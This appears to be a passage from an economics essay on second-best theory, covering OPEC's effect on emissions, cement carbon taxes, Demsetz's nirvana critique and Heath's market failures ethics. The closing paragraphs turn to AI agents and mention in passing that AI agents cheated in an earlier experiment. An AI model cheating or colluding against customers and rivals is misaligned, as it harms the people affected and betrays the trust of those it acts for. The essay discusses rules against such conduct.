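The right rule can also depend on which goods people use together. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarizes an example from the original paper about a country that makes one good and imports two others. Suppose it bakes its own bread and imports tea, and the government can't remove an existing duty on tea. The duty leads people to buy too much bread and too little tea. What the government should do about a second import depends on what that import is:

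- If it is butter, which people eat with bread, the best duty is higher than the one on tea.
- If it is sugar, which people put in tea, the government should subsidize it.
- If it is a substitute for both bread and tea, the best duty is somewhere between zero and the duty on tea.

With no duty on tea, the best policy in all three cases would be free trade.

A failure in one market can be ignored elsewhere only if the markets don't affect each other. Lipsey accepts this exception but knows of few cases where anyone has shown that it applies.

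Nothing in the proof is specific to markets. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a version for any ideal that has several features, given a measure of how desirable each combination of features is. Ideals can still be useful guides. If desirability changes smoothly, an arrangement close to the ideal in every respect is nearly as good. Nine firms that pay the full tax, for example, achieve $792 of the possible $800. The danger is meeting some conditions exactly while another fails badly. *Assessing ideal theories* similarly concludes that the theorem is no general argument against modelling reforms on an ideal, but that reformers need to work out what each change would cause.

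### Acting without knowing the best policy

Some critics read the theory as advice to do nothing until someone has calculated the best policy for the whole economy. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey replies that he and Lancaster meant it only as a warning against applying the rules for a perfect economy one at a time. He writes that if he had believed the critics' version, he would never have given anyone policy advice.

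The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that following the ordinary rules is still best on average when we know very little. Suppose $60 would be the right price if the rest of the economy were efficient, but a failure somewhere else has moved the right price to either $50 or $70, and we can't tell which. In the example above, being $10 away from the right price costs $50 and being $20 away costs $200. A price of $60 loses $50 for certain, while a guess of $70 loses either nothing or $200, an average of $100.

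Lipsey objects that this reasoning assumes an economy that was efficient until something disturbed it, but real markets don't start out efficient. He argues that if we don't know which direction of change would improve matters, the same reasoning supports leaving a market as it is. The dispute matters less when one failure is large and well understood. Lipsey doesn't object to taxing heavy polluters, for example.

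He recommends asking narrower questions, such as how to cut emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost. One of his examples is Ontario Hydro, which for years priced electricity at the average cost of its cheap and expensive plants. Whenever demand exceeded supply, it built another expensive plant, although customers would not have paid what the new electricity cost. One can see this mistake without modeling the whole economy.

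### How large the effects are

In 1971 the economist Arnold Harberger argued that these complications are usually manageable. A small policy change has important side effects only in markets that respond to it and already have a significant failure, and he thought there were few such markets. Lipsey thinks nearly every market has such a failure. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, in the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the whole theory as fit for blackboard demonstrations but no help with real public issues.

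The evidence comes from particular industries. Oil is a fairly close match for the polluting monopoly, because the OPEC cartel holds back production to raise the price. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares actual oil production from 1970 to 2021 with what a perfectly competitive market would have produced. It estimates that market power, mostly OPEC's, kept about 68 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air over that period, roughly what three years of oil consumption emits today.

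Asker and colleagues put the benefit at $4.1 trillion in present value, more than market power cost the world by distorting production. When OPEC leaves its cheap oil in the ground, other producers pump oil that is more expensive and usually dirtier. The estimate includes the carbon this adds, which is much less than the lower total output saves. The result depends on valuing the harm at $250 a tonne, and a lower figure would shrink the benefit in proportion. They leave out the money that passed from oil consumers to producers, and they don't recommend cartels as climate policy.

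The cement industry shows how a pollution tax can go wrong. In 1969 James Buchanan warned that taxing the full harm from pollution is right only in competitive industries. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from such a tax would probably far exceed any loss from market power. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan tested these claims in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2016), using a model of the American cement industry, where a few firms dominate and emissions are high.

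Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* reports that if a ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of harm, the best carbon tax on inland cement plants is only $15, because these plants already charge too much and produce too little. On the coast, the best tax is $5, because a higher tax would also shift sales to imported cement that pollutes just as much. Taxing the carbon in imports as well would raise the best coastal tax to $25. If the harm is $30 a ton, charging firms the full $30 makes society $18 billion worse off.

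So Buchanan was right about this industry, but the table above suggests that Oates and Strassmann could be right about industries with somewhat more competition. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) found that when taxes already discourage work, monopoly changes the effect of pollution policy in two opposite ways, which can cancel out.

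### Real markets and real governments

The economist Dani Rodrik wrote that the first theorem's long list of conditions proves that well-designed interventions can improve on markets. In *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*, on Marginal Revolution, Alex Tabarrok points out that this doesn't follow, because the conditions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. A market that violates them may still be efficient, like the polluting monopoly, or nearly efficient, like the markets of random bidders. Tabarrok adds that an inefficient market can still be useful, just as his car engine gets him to work despite being far from perfectly efficient.

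He is right about the logic, but Rodrik's conclusion has other support. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved directly that some tax or subsidy could nearly always improve a market with hidden information. They did not prove that a real government would choose the right one.

Harold Demsetz made that question central in 1969. He accused economists of taking a "nirvana approach", which compares real markets with an ideal when the actual choice is between imperfect institutions. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other body not seeking profit should therefore finance it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this approach to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then awards the prize to the second without seeing them skate. Demsetz conceded that Arrow discussed some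 problems with government funding, but only briefly at the end.

Demsetz also thought economists ignored costs. If a kind of insurance doesn't exist because it would cost more to provide than it is worth, its absence isn't a failure, just as mining isn't inefficient because some ore stays in the ground. And if the trouble is that people are cautious or careless, officials can have the same faults. He suggested that politicians pass up improvements to the postal service because they fear losing votes if postal workers lose their jobs.

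The Fraser Institute goes further and counts the absence of such contracts as a success of the market. This conclusion is too hasty, because even when the cost of a contract is real, there can be room for improvement. Lipsey gives the example of information that is too expensive for each person to gather alone. Suppose it costs $500 to find out whether a heater is safe, and a thousand buyers would each pay $10 to know. No buyer will pay for the test alone, but a government could run it once and charge everyone 50 cents. A private company could try the same thing, though it might struggle to stop customers from sharing the result.

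Demsetz's test is fair if it applies to both sides. Many governments subsidize coal, although Pigou's argument implies that they should tax it, and a captured regulator may be worse than none. But assuming that governments fail is no better than assuming that they succeed. The cement study comes close to the comparison Demsetz wanted because it evaluates several policies that governments actually use or consider, but it assumes that governments would run them as designed.

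Lipsey ends up closer to Demsetz than one might expect. He defends markets because they coordinate people better than any known alternative, whether or not they are efficient. On this view, anyone who wants to interfere with competition, including a firm that wants to restrict it, needs a good argument.

### Competing without exploiting failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks competitors themselves should make up for some of what markets and governments get wrong. Trying to take away a neighbour's livelihood would be unkind in ordinary life. Heath argues that a firm may do this to its rivals because competition leads to efficient results, but that this excuse doesn't cover profits made from a market failure. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up his "market failures approach" in the motto "Do not exploit market failures." For example, a gym may undercut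 its rival by running at a lower cost, but not by hiding its charges.

Heath's rules include keeping harm to outsiders low and competing only through price and quality. A review of his 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* stresses that he bases them on efficiency rather than on rights or fairness. He hopes this will let people who disagree about equality accept them.

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, uses the theory of the second best against Heath. He argues that if meeting more of the conditions doesn't reliably make a market more efficient, no ethical rules follow from those conditions. The polluting monopolist is a good test of this argument. If it stopped using its market power and charged $20, the net gain would fall from $800 to zero. If it counted the pollution as a cost but still used its market power, the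 gain would fall to $600. If it did both, it would charge $60 and sell 40 units, as it did when it acted selfishly.

A firm can follow every rule and still achieve little because others don't. A coastal cement maker that raised its price to reflect its emissions would lose customers to importers that emit as much. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, also doubts that the approach in its present form is very relevant to real business.

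Endörfer and Larue object that the approach is too permissive even in a perfect market. A grower whose apples go out of fashion may starve, like the landless villagers, even though every condition of the theorem holds. In imperfect markets, they argue, the approach is too demanding, because managers would have to know what an efficient market would have done, but requiring only that deals benefit both sides would be too lenient. They would keep the requirement of mutual benefit and also forbid firms to discriminate, or to exploit a market failure when they can foresee that this will cause serious harm.

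This narrower version would be easier to give to an AI agent. An agent told to avoid exploiting any market failure would face the same problem as Heath's managers. For example, it might do harm by charging a competitive price for a polluting product. A short list of forbidden acts, such as hiding charges, making false claims about products or coordinating prices with rivals, is easier to follow and to check. It is also less exposed to Steinberg's objection, since a lie about a product will seldom cancel out some other failure. Agents can respond to such instructions, as the AI experts did when a sentence about fairness nearly ended their cheating.

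But a firm whose agent follows the list may lose business to one whose agent doesn't, as the honest gym did. Human managers have the same problem, but many competing firms rent their AI agents from the same few developers. A developer that built the list into its models would bind all its customers, so none of them would lose business to another by following it. Customers could still switch to a developer that left the list out, unless the law required every developer to include it.
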